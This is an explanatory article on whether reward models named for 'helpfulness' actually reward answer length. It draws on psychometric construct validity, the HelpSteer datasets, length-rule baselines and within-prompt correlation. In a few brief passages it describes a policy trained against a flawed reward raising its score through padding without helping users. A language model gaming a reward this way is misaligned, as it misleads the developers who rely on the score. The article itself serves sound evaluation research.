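# Testing whether a "helpfulness" reward model measures helpfulness or length

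## Reward models, their names, and construct validity

A reward model is a machine-learning model that takes a prompt and an answer and returns a single number, the reward. Developers of language models use the reward to estimate how good the answer is, and they train their language models to produce answers with high rewards. Many reward models are named after the quality they are meant to score, such as "helpfulness" or "harmlessness". The name is accurate only if the reward measures that quality. For helpfulness models, the best-studied threat to this is length bias, in which an answer's length changes its reward even when everything that makes the answer helpful stays the same.

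In an invented example, a user asks how many days a leap year has. One answer reads "366; the extra day is 29 February." Another gives the same information but also restates the question, remarks that calendars have a long history, repeats the total and offers further help. A "helpfulness" reward model gives the short answer 1.0 and the padded one 2.2, although the padding adds nothing useful and takes longer to read. One such pair is weak evidence, since every reward model makes mistakes. If extra words by themselves raise the reward across many prompts, there is reason to doubt that the name "helpfulness" fits what the model measures.

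### Training on preference pairs

Developers usually train a reward model on preference pairs, each made up of two answers to one prompt and a label marking the preferred answer. The label need not come from a person who read both answers. In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) trained reward models on three popular datasets of "helpfulness" preferences, each labeled in a different way. In WebGPT (19,600 examples), people compared long answers to open-ended questions. In Stack, a collection of technical questions from the StackExchange forums, the answer with more upvotes counts as preferred; the researchers used 100,000 pairs. The 40,000 preferences in RLCD are synthetic. A language model wrote both answers, and the one whose prompt contained an added phrase such as "generate unhelpful outputs" was automatically labeled worse.

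The step from labels to scores uses a formula that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952 for comparing items in pairs:

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{e^{R(x,y_1)}}{e^{R(x,y_1)} + e^{R(x,y_2)}}$$

Here *x* is the prompt, *y*₁ and *y*₂ are the answers, *R* is the reward, and *P* is the probability that the label favours *y*₁. For the leap-year answers, *e* to the power 2.2 is about 9.03 and *e* to the power 1.0 is about 2.72, so the predicted probability that the label favours the padded answer is 9.03 / (9.03 + 2.72), or about 77 per cent. Adding 5 to both rewards would leave that probability unchanged, so a reward can be interpreted only by comparing it with the reward for another answer to the same prompt.

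Training adjusts the reward model's parameters to make the labels in the data as probable as possible. The usual penalty for a pair is the negative logarithm of the probability the model assigned to the actual label. At these scores, the penalty is 0.26 if the labeller chose the padded answer and 1.46 if they chose the short one. In the second case, training pushes the two scores towards the opposite order. If 77 out of 100 labellers chose the padded answer, the average penalty would be lowest when the gap between the scores was about 1.2. That is the gap in the original example, so a model with those scores would have learned its labels perfectly.

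The name "helpfulness" comes from the labellers' instructions or the dataset's title, not from anything in the formula. A model can lower the penalty by using any feature of an answer that predicts the labels, even one unrelated to helping a user. Researchers call a feature a shortcut when it predicts the labels but isn't what the name refers to. Length and formatting are the usual examples.

The standard check on a reward model is held-out accuracy, the share of preference pairs not used in training for which the model scores the preferred answer higher. Random guessing would score about 50 per cent. Singhal and colleagues report 61.5 per cent for their standard reward model on WebGPT, 70 per cent on Stack and 80 per cent on RLCD. With an evaluation set of about 1,600 pairs, the WebGPT figure amounts to roughly 980 pairs ranked in the labelled order. Accuracy doesn't depend on how far apart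 the two scores are, so a preferred answer that wins by 0.01 counts as much as one that wins by 5.

Developers use the finished reward model in two ways. They can rank answers with it, for instance by best-of-N sampling, where a language model writes N answers and the developer keeps the one with the highest reward. They can also train the language model, which the literature calls the policy, to write answers that earn more reward. They do this with a reinforcement-learning algorithm, often proximal policy optimization (PPO), which usually also penalizes the policy for moving too far from its starting version. Training demands more of the reward model than ranking does, because the policy can learn to write kinds of answers that developers didn't have when they checked the reward model.

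By 2026, preference-trained models are one source of reward among several. Developers also prompt a language model to grade answers as a judge, or they write a rubric, a list of criteria that an answer should meet, and turn the grades into a reward. A judge instructed to rate "helpfulness" raises the same question as a reward model with that name. *Reward Models are Metrics in a Trench Coat* (2025) places reward models in the same family as the automatic metrics that researchers use for evaluation, because both are meant to model human preferences about output quality. The main exception is a task with a checkable result, such as a mathematics problem, where the reward can come from comparing the answer with a known solution. A reward called "correct" then has a definite standard, which helpfulness lacks.

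### Construct validity

Psychologists had already faced this difficulty in testing anxiety, intelligence and personality, which an examiner cannot observe directly. They call such a property a construct, and construct validity is the degree to which evidence supports reading a score as a measure of the construct it is named after. A committee of the American Psychological Association introduced the term in the early 1950s, and Cronbach and Meehl (1955) worked out what it required in *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests*. They argued that construct validity becomes an issue whenever no available criterion fully defines the quality the tester wants to measure.

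Measuring a reward model's held-out accuracy follows an older procedure that Cronbach and Meehl call criterion-oriented. The investigator chooses an independent measure, the criterion, and computes how well the test agrees with it. For a reward model, the criterion is the label. They describe a case where this goes wrong. A psychologist wants to know whether a patient who counts the dots on a test figure shows "compulsive rigidity", and compares the dot-counting with a psychiatrist's ratings. One patient does not count dots, but the psychiatrist rates him as rigid, partly because he leaned over to straighten a skewed desk blotter. Straightening a blotter is no better a sample of rigidity than counting dots, and "compulsive rigidity" was never supposed to mean the impression a patient makes on psychiatrists. Similarly, "helpful" does not mean "chosen by a labeller who had a minute to compare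 two answers". If labellers tend to pick the padded answer because it looks thorough, a reward model can agree with them closely and still fail to measure helpfulness.

The criterion can even be worse than the test. Alfred Binet's intelligence scale was first accepted because children's scores agreed with their schoolteachers' judgements. Later, when a child scored 135 and three teachers complained that the child was stupid, psychologists trusted the score and looked for what had biased the teachers. A reward model might likewise come to track helpfulness better than its own labels do. If it ranked the short leap-year answer first where most labellers had chosen the padded one, that would count as an error in held-out accuracy. But psychologists had reasons to trust the scale beyond the teachers' opinions, and a developer who wants to overrule the labels also needs evidence beyond the labels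 themselves.

If a developer defines helpfulness as whatever the labellers choose, held-out accuracy is all the validation needed, but the developer can then claim only that the reward model predicts the choices of similar labellers on similar pairs. This definition is coherent, and some psychologists of the 1950s took the equivalent position on tests. However, it doesn't support claims about new situations. Cronbach and Meehl point out that a counsellor has to forecast behaviour in new and even unique situations, for which nobody has measured how well the test predicts, and that such forecasts depend on what people know about the general construct. Anyone who applies a reward model to new prompts, new users or a new policy is in the counsellor's position.

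To test a claim about what a score measures, Cronbach and Meehl ask what else should be true if the claim is right. Their example is a test X that correlates .50 with palm sweating in students told they have failed a psychology exam. Reporting that correlation needs no further defence, but claiming that X measures proneness to anxiety does, because X might instead measure academic aspiration, since ambitious students would also sweat at the news. In the example, X also correlates .45 with fraternity brothers' ratings of tenseness, .55 with loss of intellectual efficiency under painful electric shock and .68 with an existing anxiety scale. Its correlations with social class, vocational aim and value-orientation are negligible, which is evidence against the aspiration interpretation. For a helpfulness model, the rival interpretation is that the score measures length, and the useful observations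 are those where the two interpretations predict different scores, such as a long answer that is useless or a short one that fully answers the question.

Several threats to the validity of psychological tests have close counterparts in reward models. One is response sets, which are habits of answering that have little to do with an item's content. In one test of reasoning about data, scores depended strongly on a tendency to choose "probably true" over "certainly true" whatever the item was about. A reward that rises with word count regardless of the question would be open to the same objection. Another threat is coaching, and training a policy against a reward model is coaching on a very large scale. Coaching that improves a pupil's schoolwork along with the test score doesn't undermine the claim that the test measures intellectual functioning, but coaching that raises only the score does.

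Validity is a matter of degree, and Cronbach and Meehl show how one might set limits on it. If "creativity" is defined to exclude knowledge, and a creativity test correlates .40 with a test of arithmetic knowledge, then at least 16 per cent (.40 squared) of the reliable variation in the creativity scores is irrelevant to creativity. This calculation depends on a definition that keeps the two properties separate. Helpfulness cannot be defined as independent of length, because some questions need a long answer. A correlation between reward and length therefore does not by itself set an upper limit on a reward model's validity.

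Campbell and Fiske (1959), in *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix*, made the comparison with rivals a formal requirement. They asked for convergent evidence, which shows that independent ways of measuring the same trait agree. They also asked for discriminant evidence that the measure does not agree too closely with measures of other things. A helpfulness reward should, for example, correlate with users' success at their tasks, and more strongly than it correlates with word count.

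Researchers most easily leave out the discriminant requirement. A 1936 study by R. L. Thorndike shows the kind of problem it can reveal. The George Washington Social Intelligence Test had memory, comprehension and vocabulary subtests with social content, and a companion test of "mental alertness" had subtests of the same three forms. In Campbell and Fiske's reanalysis, the social-intelligence subtests correlated only .30, .23 and .31 with one another, but .31, .48 and .47 with the mental-alertness subtests of the same form. The comparison gave no reason to think that social intelligence was separate from mental alertness, though someone who looked only at the social subtests could have taken their positive correlations for mild support.

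Using independent methods matters as much as choosing the right traits. On Campbell and Fiske's account, every test combines some content with a procedure for measuring it, and the scores reflect both. Agreement between two very similar procedures is closer to reliability, meaning that a measurement gives similar results when repeated, than to validity. Two reward models trained on the same labels may thus agree almost perfectly about the leap-year answers because both reward padding. Campbell and Fiske add that the line between trait and method depends on what the tester intends, so a response set that is unwanted in one study may be the trait of interest in another. A reward that follows word count would be an excellent measure of verbosity, and it counts as biased only because it is called a measure of helpfulness.

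The testing theorist Samuel Messick later distinguished construct-irrelevant variance, where scores differ for reasons outside the construct, from construct underrepresentation, where the test leaves out part of the construct. Extra reward for padding is construct-irrelevant variance. If a helpfulness model's scores don't distinguish true answers from false ones, that is construct underrepresentation, and removing the reward for padding won't fix it. Michael Kane, another testing theorist, treated validation as an argument for a stated interpretation and use of the scores, in which every assumption between score and decision is open to challenge. On his view, a reward model has to be validated for each use. There may be a sound case for using it to choose among four existing answers but not for using the same scores, with the same length bias, to train a policy.

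Researchers have begun to apply these ideas to AI. *Measuring what Matters* (2025) applies the psychologists' categories to benchmarks, the fixed test sets on which developers compare language models, and *Measuring the Machine* (2026) treats validity as a cumulative argument from several kinds of evidence that a checklist cannot replace. According to *Measurement Without Validity* (2026), construct validity has had limited attention in AI evaluation, even though Jacobs and Wallach had already shown that fairness metrics routinely measure something other than their stated targets. Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, describes a similar error with benchmarks, in which researchers mostly report a result on a set of mathematics problems as if it were mathematical ability, although users care about the ability and hardly at all about the set.

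### A name is a claim

Psychologists use the term "jingle fallacy" for the mistake of assuming that two things are the same because they share a name. Cronbach and Meehl give an example without using the term. One psychologist uses "aggressiveness" to mean open assault on other people, while another also includes repressed hostility. Evidence that persuades the second psychologist that a test measures aggressiveness may persuade the first that it does not. Cronbach and Meehl conclude that anyone who offers a test as a measure of a construct must specify the construct clearly enough for others to accept or reject it.

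The three datasets that Singhal and colleagues used invite the same mistake. Each goes by "helpfulness", but one records what people chose in a side-by-side comparison, one records upvotes on a forum, and one records which prompt a language model had received. Upvotes may go to an answer that came early or that entertained its readers. An accuracy of 80 per cent on the synthetic pairs and 61.5 per cent on the human comparisons are not two readings of one property, and the model with the higher figure is not thereby the better judge of help. (The opposite error, taking one thing for two because it has two names, is the jangle fallacy; "social intelligence" and "mental alertness" come close to a case of it.)

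A test can also have a definite procedure and still not measure the trait it is named for. Many studies had measured "empathy" by asking a judge to observe someone briefly and then predict that person's answers to a questionnaire. Cronbach and Meehl cite a mathematical analysis showing that the scores depended on several traits of the judge that affect how he perceives anyone, so the scores could not serve as evidence that he had understood the particular person he observed. A helpfulness reward model may have a similar problem with length. One can count the words in an answer without reading the prompt, so a reward that depends largely on length is weak evidence of whether the answer helped with that particular question.

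McDermott (1976), in *Artificial intelligence meets natural stupidity*, objected to researchers who named parts of their programs "UNDERSTAND" or "GOAL", and called such names wishful mnemonics. A researcher who names his program's main loop "UNDERSTAND" has assumed what he set out to show, and he is the person most likely to be misled. McDermott's remedy was to call the loop "G0034" and see whether anyone could still be convinced that it carried out some part of understanding.

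The remedy works on reward models. Suppose the leap-year model is renamed R-12. The sentence "R-12 ranks the labelled answer higher in 61.5 per cent of held-out pairs" means the same as it did under the old name. "The new policy scores higher on R-12" is still accurate, but it no longer suggests that users are better off. The score alone does not support "The new policy is more helpful". That claim also requires R-12 to track helpfulness in the answers the new policy writes, which the old name implied.

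In *Why AI is Harder Than We Think*, Mitchell (2021) argues that words such as "read" and "understand", which companies apply to their systems as shorthand, can mislead the public and the press, and can unconsciously shape how experts think about their own systems. A reward model's name can therefore matter even if engineers chose it only because it is easier to remember than "R-12", and even if they know what the model is. Mitchell extends her point to benchmarks named after the skills that researchers hope they test. After the best machines passed the measured human score on datasets with "reading comprehension" or "language understanding" in their titles, headlines announced that computers were getting better than people at reading, although the benchmarks tested only narrow versions of those skills and many could be passed using shortcuts.

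The reply holds in some cases. A group may train forty reward models, call the twelfth "helpfulness", and choose among them only by reading answers and measuring behaviour. If replacing the label with a number would change none of the group's decisions, nobody is relying on the label and it needs no defence. Researchers also don't need complete proof before they name something. The Binet scale had its name long before psychologists had worked out what it measured, and a provisional name does little harm among people who are still testing it.

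The name "helpfulness" becomes a problem as soon as someone draws a conclusion from it. A product manager may approve a release because a chart shows that "helpfulness" has gone up. Another laboratory may download the model because of its title and use it to rank answers to medical questions, which were absent from the training pairs. The original team may train on the score because it wants more helpful answers. If the model rewards padding, each of them will get longer answers that are scored as more helpful.

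## What the name "helpfulness" predicts about length

The claim that a reward model measures helpfulness can be tested only once it is clear what the claim rules out. For length, this means deciding which effects of an answer's length on its reward are consistent with measuring helpfulness. Developers who named their reward models "helpfulness" models gave some guidance in the questions they asked annotators.

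### What developers asked annotators

*Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones et al., 2022) describes how Anthropic collected about 118,000 helpfulness comparisons. The researchers asked crowdworkers to chat with a language model, request help with any task that needs only text, and choose "the more helpful and honest response" from two at each turn. They chose not to define "helpful" and mostly let the crowdworkers use their own intuitions. Roughly 20 people supplied about 80 per cent of the data in the early part of the project, so a small group's intuitions largely determined what "helpful" meant in that data.

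Even this loosely defined "helpfulness" was never meant to favour length as such. According to the more detailed instructions, someone who asks for something practical just wants a concise response, and an assistant shouldn't fill the conversation with chatter. A later message suggested that workers ask for either a very concise answer or a very thorough and lengthy one, and reward the model for complying.

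Bai and colleagues gave several kinds of evidence for the name. The differences between their helpfulness model's scores predicted how often crowdworkers would choose the higher-scoring answer, almost exactly as the Bradley–Terry formula requires. Models trained on both the helpfulness and harmlessness data also matched 86 per cent of the labels in a separate set of comparisons for helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness, on which people averaged 75 per cent. The match with the formula shows that the scores predict crowdworkers' choices, but Anthropic's own researchers agreed with those choices only about 63 per cent of the time. The separate comparisons are better evidence because their labels came from elsewhere. The models' worst error there was on a question about how a US presidential election works. One answer was an admission of not knowing, with a suggestion to search the web, and the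 other was a long, confident explanation with wrong numbers of electors. The models strongly preferred the long answer, though length may not have caused the error, since that answer also looks far more informative.

Meta trained two reward models for its chatbot, one named Helpfulness and one named Safety. *Llama 2* (2023) defines helpfulness as how well an answer fulfils the user's request and provides the requested information. Annotators wrote a prompt, chose the better of two answers under criteria for helpfulness, and recorded how much better it was. The evidence for the name was accuracy on held-out data. On Meta's helpfulness comparisons, the Helpfulness model ranked 63.2 per cent of pairs in the same order as the annotators, and the Safety model 56.2 per cent. Where annotators had called one answer "significantly better", the Helpfulness model reached 80.7 per cent.

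These figures provide a partial discriminant test, since each model did best on its own kind of comparison. But the Helpfulness model also ranked 62.8 per cent of the safety pairs correctly, almost the same as its accuracy on the helpfulness pairs, possibly because its training data included safety comparisons. The test doesn't separate helpfulness from length, because a preference for longer answers could raise accuracy on both sets.

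In *HelpSteer*, Wang, Dong and colleagues (2023) at NVIDIA treated length as a separate property from helpfulness. They complained that existing datasets didn't specify what made one answer more helpful than another, so models could learn to prefer long, unhelpful answers. Their annotators rated each answer from 0 to 4 on helpfulness ("How useful and helpful the overall response is"), correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. Across the 37,120 rated answers, helpfulness correlated .85 with correctness and .26 with verbosity.

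*HelpSteer2* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2024) describes the successor dataset. At least three people rated every answer, and the correlation between helpfulness and verbosity fell to .06. The guidelines include an example where the shorter answer is more helpful. The question is whether a paragraph about a pop song contains religious comments, yes or no. "No" gets 4 for helpfulness and 0 for verbosity, while "There are no religious comments in the paragraph" gets 3 for helpfulness and 2 for verbosity. Both answers get full marks for correctness.

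Two kinds of evidence again supported the name. Annotators' agreement on helpfulness was .79, where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance, after the researchers discarded about half of all annotations, partly for disagreement. The best reward model trained on the data scored 92.0 per cent on RewardBench, a public test of reward models, the highest result in June 2024. Wang and colleagues argue that a model trained to predict verbosity separately can distinguish it from overall quality. This is possible but not guaranteed, because the helpfulness output can still draw on length wherever length predicts the ratings. The team then trained language models using a weighted sum of the helpfulness, correctness and coherence outputs, which they called "goodness".

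"Verbosity" needs the same care as "helpfulness" because studies define it differently. The HelpSteer scale runs from succinct to wordy, relative to what the prompt leads a user to expect, and a score of 4 is no better than a 2. *Robust Preference Alignment via Directional Neighborhood Consensus* (2025) reports a human study on HelpSteer2 data in which the instructions define verbosity as how appropriate the length is, so an answer can lose marks for being too short or too long. Helpfulness should correlate strongly with verbosity in the second sense and perhaps hardly at all in the first. Comparing the two correlations because both measures are called "verbosity" is an example of the jingle fallacy.

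### Three relations between length and helpfulness

Longer answers often help more because they contain more of what the user needs. Someone who asks how to change a tyre needs to know to loosen the nuts before jacking up the car, and an answer with that step is longer than one without it. The extra words help only because they describe the step, so repeating it would add the same length without making the answer more helpful.

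Length can also accompany quality in a dataset without contributing to it. Suppose a strong language model and a weak one answer the same questions, and the strong one happens to be more talkative. Its answers will be longer and better, and length becomes a shortcut for a reward model trained on the comparisons, even if the strong model's extra words are all pleasantries. The HelpSteer datasets show how such a pattern could arise. For HelpSteer2 the team used mostly stronger language models, whose answers were three times as long on average (1,493 characters against 497) and slightly more helpful (2.87 against 2.79). Anyone who pooled the two sets would find longer answers rated higher, partly because of which models wrote them. (The prompts and the annotators changed as well, so the comparison cannot show how much the extra length itself was worth.)

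In other cases the user asks for a length. The HelpSteer guidelines include an example prompt that asks for a two-sentence summary of a passage about blue light. Two summaries of that length score 4 for helpfulness, and a single sentence copied from the passage scores 0. The copied sentence also omits the main point, so the example doesn't isolate length. But a ten-sentence summary that included every fact would also have failed the request. *Disentangling Length Bias in Preference Learning via Response-Conditioned Modeling* (Cai, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) trains a reward model to separate people's preferences about meaning from a prompt's explicit length requirements. It reports that fine-tuned language models consistently struggle to follow such requirements.

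The three relations predict different results when someone changes an answer's length but not its content. If length matters only because needed information takes space, or if it only correlates with quality in the data, the change should not raise the reward. If the user asked for a certain length, moving the answer toward that length should raise the reward, and the prompt determines whether that means lengthening or shortening it. A correlation between reward and length over a whole dataset mixes all three relations.

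### When people prefer longer answers

Hu, Song and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations*, propose a way of dividing up the preference for long answers. They write the quality *Q* that an annotator *e* sees in an answer *z* to an instruction *x* as

$$Q_e(z \mid x) \propto D_e(z \mid x) + H_e(z \mid x)$$

*D*, desirability, is the probability that the annotator would accept the answer. It depends on factors such as consistency and toxicity but, by definition, not on length. *H*, information mass, is the amount of information in the answer, estimated by its conditional entropy. It usually grows with length. The formula is best read as a sketch, because it adds a probability to an entropy, and the two have no common unit.

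The language model GPT-4 was the judge in a test of the split. Answers pasted three times in a row, which left the information mass unchanged, lost to the originals more often than they won. Long answers full of broad, unrelated detail also lost. Answers written to be detailed beat ordinary ones, which beat answers written to be concise. These results suggest that GPT-4 favoured long answers for their information, though a language model's choices are only indirect evidence about people's.

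Hu and colleagues also had people compare GPT-4's concise or detailed answers with its ordinary ones on the 805 instructions of a test called AlpacaEval. Participants chose the concise answer 10.8 per cent of the time and the detailed answer 61.6 per cent. The researchers then replaced the ordinary answers with others from the same length band as the answer under test (0 to 200 words, 200 to 400, and so on). The concise answers won 29.6 per cent of these comparisons and the detailed ones 56.0 per cent. Both figures moved about halfway towards an even split, so a good part of the preference was tied to length or to the content that comes with it. The experiment cannot separate the two, because the replacement answers differed in content as well as length.

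People did not always choose the longer answer. For an AlpacaEval prompt about whether a tweet was offensive, GPT-4 chose a verbose reply of more than 500 words, while the human participants chose a much shorter reference answer. The researchers explained that such a simple question didn't warrant the length. This is a single case, picked to illustrate their method, but it is consistent with the yes-or-no example in the HelpSteer2 guidelines.

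More recent evidence comes from the reasons annotators write down. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025) contains human comparisons across several task types and languages, each with a justification of one or two sentences. Words about length or detail, such as "concise", "thorough" or "verbose", appear in 31.2 per cent of the justifications, while words such as "helpful" or "useful" appear in 16.5 per cent. In the preceding dataset, whose justifications were more than twice as long, the figures were 46.5 and 39.2 per cent. The count doesn't separate praise for thoroughness from complaints about rambling, so it shows that annotators often consider length but not whether they count it for or against a response.

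Annotators in *HelpSteer2-Preference* (2024), the study of that preceding dataset, were told to focus on the substance of an answer, and only 5.9 per cent of their justifications mentioned stylistic factors. The researchers took this as a sign that the guidance had worked, but they classified verbosity separately from style, so the figure does not cover length. Written reasons are also limited evidence of what caused a preference, because an annotator impressed by a long answer may write that it was "more accurate".

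### Is length part of helpfulness?

On one view, length is part of helpfulness, and removing its influence damages the measure. The main reason, given by Wang and colleagues in *HelpSteer*, is that people may prefer long answers because those answers are likely to contain additional relevant information. The human results from Hu and colleagues support this view. They compared participants' choices with the length-controlled win rate, which statistically removes the part of a win rate associated with length. People chose the concise answers 10.8 per cent of the time, but the length-controlled win rate for those answers was 35.2 per cent. If people's choices are the standard, the correction made the estimate much worse.

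A training result also suggests that detail helps. When the HelpSteer team left the verbosity ratings out of their training data, the resulting language model's score on MT Bench, a set of 80 two-part questions, fell from 7.54 to 7.07. But GPT-4 graded the answers, and it favours detailed ones, so the drop is weak evidence.

On the opposing view, length is contamination. Every word takes the user time to read, and the information is what helped, which a better writer could have given in less space. The .06 correlation in HelpSteer2 fits this view, since annotators with detailed guidelines gave wordy answers almost no extra credit. Another possible explanation is that answers in the first HelpSteer dataset were terse, so a longer one often filled a gap, whereas those in HelpSteer2 were already long enough that more words added less. If so, the value of length depends on how much has already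 been said, and neither correlation describes helpfulness in general.

People who think length is part of helpfulness and people who think it is contamination agree about most individual answers. Neither group wants the leap-year answer padded or the tyre instructions cut short. They differ over what to do when nobody can separate length from information. Subtracting a fixed amount of reward for every word penalises needed steps as well as padding, while leaving the reward unchanged rewards both. The sensible course is to collect evidence that separates the two, which requires a standard that both groups could accept.

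### What to require of the score

A helpfulness reward model should not give long and short answers the same reward on average. To do so on questions about changing a tyre, it would have to reward incomplete instructions as much as complete ones, or offset the difference by penalizing something else. On a prompt that asks for two sentences, its reward would not reflect the requested length.

A low correlation between reward and length is not a good standard either. An accurate reward model will show a positive correlation on a test set where the longer answers are more helpful, and a smaller one on a set where they are not. Hu and colleagues scored GPT-4's concise, ordinary and detailed answers with ten reward models, and all ten scored the detailed answers highest and the concise ones lowest. They present this as length bias, but their human participants preferred the answers in the same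 order, so the order alone cannot show whether the models were responding to length or to information.

A reward model can also have a serious fault when the correlation between reward and length is near zero. Suppose fifty extra words of padding raise the reward by 1 on yes-or-no questions, while fifty words of necessary instructions lower it by 1 on practical questions. If there are equal numbers of both kinds of question, the average effect of length is zero, even though the model scores both kinds wrongly.

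Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, reject global length neutrality as a target. Their narrower requirement is that, with the correctness of an answer held fixed, verbosity alone should not make a reward model prefer a wrong answer. They test this on grade-school mathematics, because a solution can be short or long and still be correct. A language model attempted each problem 100 times, and the researchers kept one correct solution (171 words on average) and one incorrect solution (184 words on average). The model then rewrote the correct solution to be longer, averaging 477 words. An unbiased reward model should choose the correct solution over the incorrect one equally often, whether it sees the original or the longer version.

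The target applies in both directions, which matters because some of the newer models tested penalize verbose answers. Higher accuracy can therefore be a symptom of bias. A model that simply scores longer answers higher will rank a verbose correct solution above a shorter wrong one almost every time, and so appear to be good at mathematics. To detect this bias, the tester has to compare the model's accuracy on verbose and concise correct solutions, or lengthen the wrong solution as well.

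Fein and colleagues also state a stricter target, that length should cause no difference in reward between equally correct answers. That is too strict for a helpfulness model. Under the HelpSteer2 guidelines, "No" deserves a higher score than the full sentence with the same meaning, because the user asked for yes or no. A helpfulness model can therefore reward concise answers slightly more, as long as this doesn't make a wrong answer outscore a right one. Correctness is also only one part of helpfulness. Advice and editing may have no single right answer, so a tester has to hold fixed whatever makes the answer useful, such as the points it covers, and have people confirm that the rewriting preserved those points.

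The predictions below extend the target beyond mathematics. All are compatible with a correlation between reward and length. Each concerns a pattern over many prompts, and a tester should decide how large a failure must be to matter for the intended use before looking at the scores.

| If the score measures helpfulness | Result that would count against the name |
|---|---|
| Of two answers with nearly the same length, the more helpful one usually scores higher. | The model does little better than guessing once length no longer separates the answers. |
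| Adding a step the user needs raises the reward, and adding repetition or small talk does not. | Padding raises the reward about as much as the missing step does, or the needed step lowers it. |
| A correct answer beats a wrong one about equally often whether the correct answer is concise or verbose. | Lengthening or shortening the correct answer changes how often it wins, or a wrong answer starts to win once someone lengthens it. |
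| A two-sentence answer wins when the user asks for two sentences, and a fuller one wins when the user asks for detail. | The same answer wins whichever length the user requests. |
| When a policy trains on the score, people find its new answers more helpful, even beside equally long answers from the reference policy. | The score rises, but people's preference for the new answers disappears at equal length. |

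## Held-out accuracy, length correlation, and length-matched pairs

A developer can begin to test whether a "helpfulness" reward model measures helpfulness without collecting new data. The held-out preference pairs already have labels, the reward model can score them quickly, and counting words is easy. Checks on these pairs can show how much of the model's apparent success a simple preference for longer answers would reproduce, although they cannot prove that the score measures helpfulness.

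### The length rule

The easiest check does not require the reward model. The developer applies the rule "prefer the longer answer" to every held-out pair and counts how often it matches the label. If length were unrelated to the labels, the rule would be right about half the time. A model that has learned only to favour length can be as accurate as this rule, so the developer should compare the model's accuracy with the rule's as well as with 50 per cent.

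Singhal and colleagues found that always choosing the longer answer picks the preferred one in 55.7 per cent of pairs on WebGPT, 59.6 per cent on Stack and 63.1 per cent on RLCD. Their reward models reached 61.5, 70 and 80 per cent. On WebGPT, the seven-billion-parameter model beats guessing by 11.5 points and the length rule beats it by 5.7, about half as much. The proportion is nearly the same on Stack and a little lower on RLCD. This doesn't mean the models got half of their advantage from length, because a model may choose the longer answer for reasons other than its length.

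Held-out accuracy cannot show whether a reward model measures helpfulness or length, because the held-out pairs usually come from the same annotators and language models as the training pairs. In *Loose lips sink ships*, Shen, Zheng and colleagues (2023) treat length as a confounder, a factor associated with both the quality of an answer and the label it receives. They warn that a reward model relying on such a factor can do almost perfectly on a held-out test set and still fail on data from elsewhere, where length and quality are related differently.

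Preferred answers can also tend to be shorter. *Atomic Consistency Preference Optimization for Long-Form Question Answering* (2025) examined training pairs for two language models and found that the preferred answers were generally longer in the Llama 3 data and shorter in the Phi-3 data. On the Phi-3 pairs, the shortcut would be to prefer the shorter answer. A score of 40 per cent for the "prefer the longer answer" rule is therefore as much of a warning as a score of 60 per cent.

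A high score for the rule does not show that the labels are wrong. In the human comparisons of *JudgmentBench* (2026), which used answers generated at different levels of quality, the longer answer was the better one in 99.3 per cent of pairs. Human judges picked the better answer only 66.9 per cent of the time, so always choosing the longer answer would have been far more accurate. *Preferred, Not Safer* (2026) reports that winning answers to clinical questions were also systematically longer than losing ones, but that answers people preferred tended to do worse on the criteria most important for safety. Someone with only the preference labels and word counts could not tell these two situations apart. Both studies relied on a separate standard of quality.

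### Correlation within a prompt

The length rule describes the labels, and the developer also needs to know how closely the scores follow length. The usual measure is the Pearson correlation, which runs from −1 to 1 and shows how closely a set of points follows a straight line. The developer samples several answers to one prompt, scores them, and calculates

$$r_x = \frac{\sum_{i=1}^{n}(L_i-\bar{L})(R_i-\bar{R})}{\sqrt{\sum_{i=1}^{n}(L_i-\bar{L})^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_{i=1}^{n}(R_i-\bar{R})^2}}$$

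Here *L* is the length of each answer, *R* is its reward, and the bars mark averages over the *n* answers to prompt *x*. The within-prompt correlation is the average of these values over many prompts.

Singhal and colleagues did this with eight answers per prompt and found average correlations of 0.72 on WebGPT, 0.55 on Stack and 0.67 on RLCD. For a prompt with a correlation of 0.72, a linear fit on length explains about half of the variance in reward (0.72² ≈ 0.52). The correlation was strongest on WebGPT, where length predicted the labels least well.

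A slight preference for length in the labels can produce that combination. Suppose the only pattern a model learns from the WebGPT pairs is that the longer answer wins 55.7 per cent of the time. The Bradley–Terry penalty is then lowest when the longer answer scores about 0.23 higher, so the model ranks the longer answer first in every pair. A correlation also doesn't measure how large the reward differences are, so it can be high even when an extra hundred words raise the reward very little.

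Calculating the correlation separately for each prompt matters because prompts differ in their typical answer length and reward. In an invented example, a model scores three answers to the leap-year question, with 10, 20 and 30 words, at 2.0, 1.5 and 1.0. It scores three answers about changing a tyre, with 110, 120 and 130 words, at 5.0, 4.5 and 4.0. For both prompts, ten extra words lower the reward by half a point, and the correlation is −1. If the developer pools all six answers, the correlation is +0.91, because the tyre answers are longer and have higher rewards. From the pooled figure, the developer could conclude that the model strongly favors longer answers, when it penalizes length on both prompts.

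Subtracting 3 from all the tyre rewards changes the pooled correlation from +0.91 to −0.16. But it does not change the ranking of answers to the same prompt or any probability in the Bradley–Terry formula, so the training data cannot determine which set of rewards is right. *Reward Bias Substitution* (Lamparth, Fein and colleagues, 2026) makes the same point about a related measure, the coefficient of length in a linear approximation of the reward. Adding a constant to all the rewards for one prompt can change this coefficient without changing the best policy for that reward. The paper also gives a version of the measure that such constants do not affect.

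Fein and colleagues found that pooling answers across prompts can make a failed correction look successful. They applied a length correction published by Huang and colleagues to five reward models and scored 64 answers to each of 512 AlpacaEval prompts. The average absolute correlation between reward and length fell from 0.316 to 0.037 when answers were pooled, but rose from about 0.10 to 0.116 within prompts. In four of the five models, the within-prompt correlation was negative after the correction, in one case −0.228. Best-of-N sampling compares answers to the same prompt, so the correction would have replaced a mild preference for longer answers with a slightly stronger average bias, mostly toward shorter ones.

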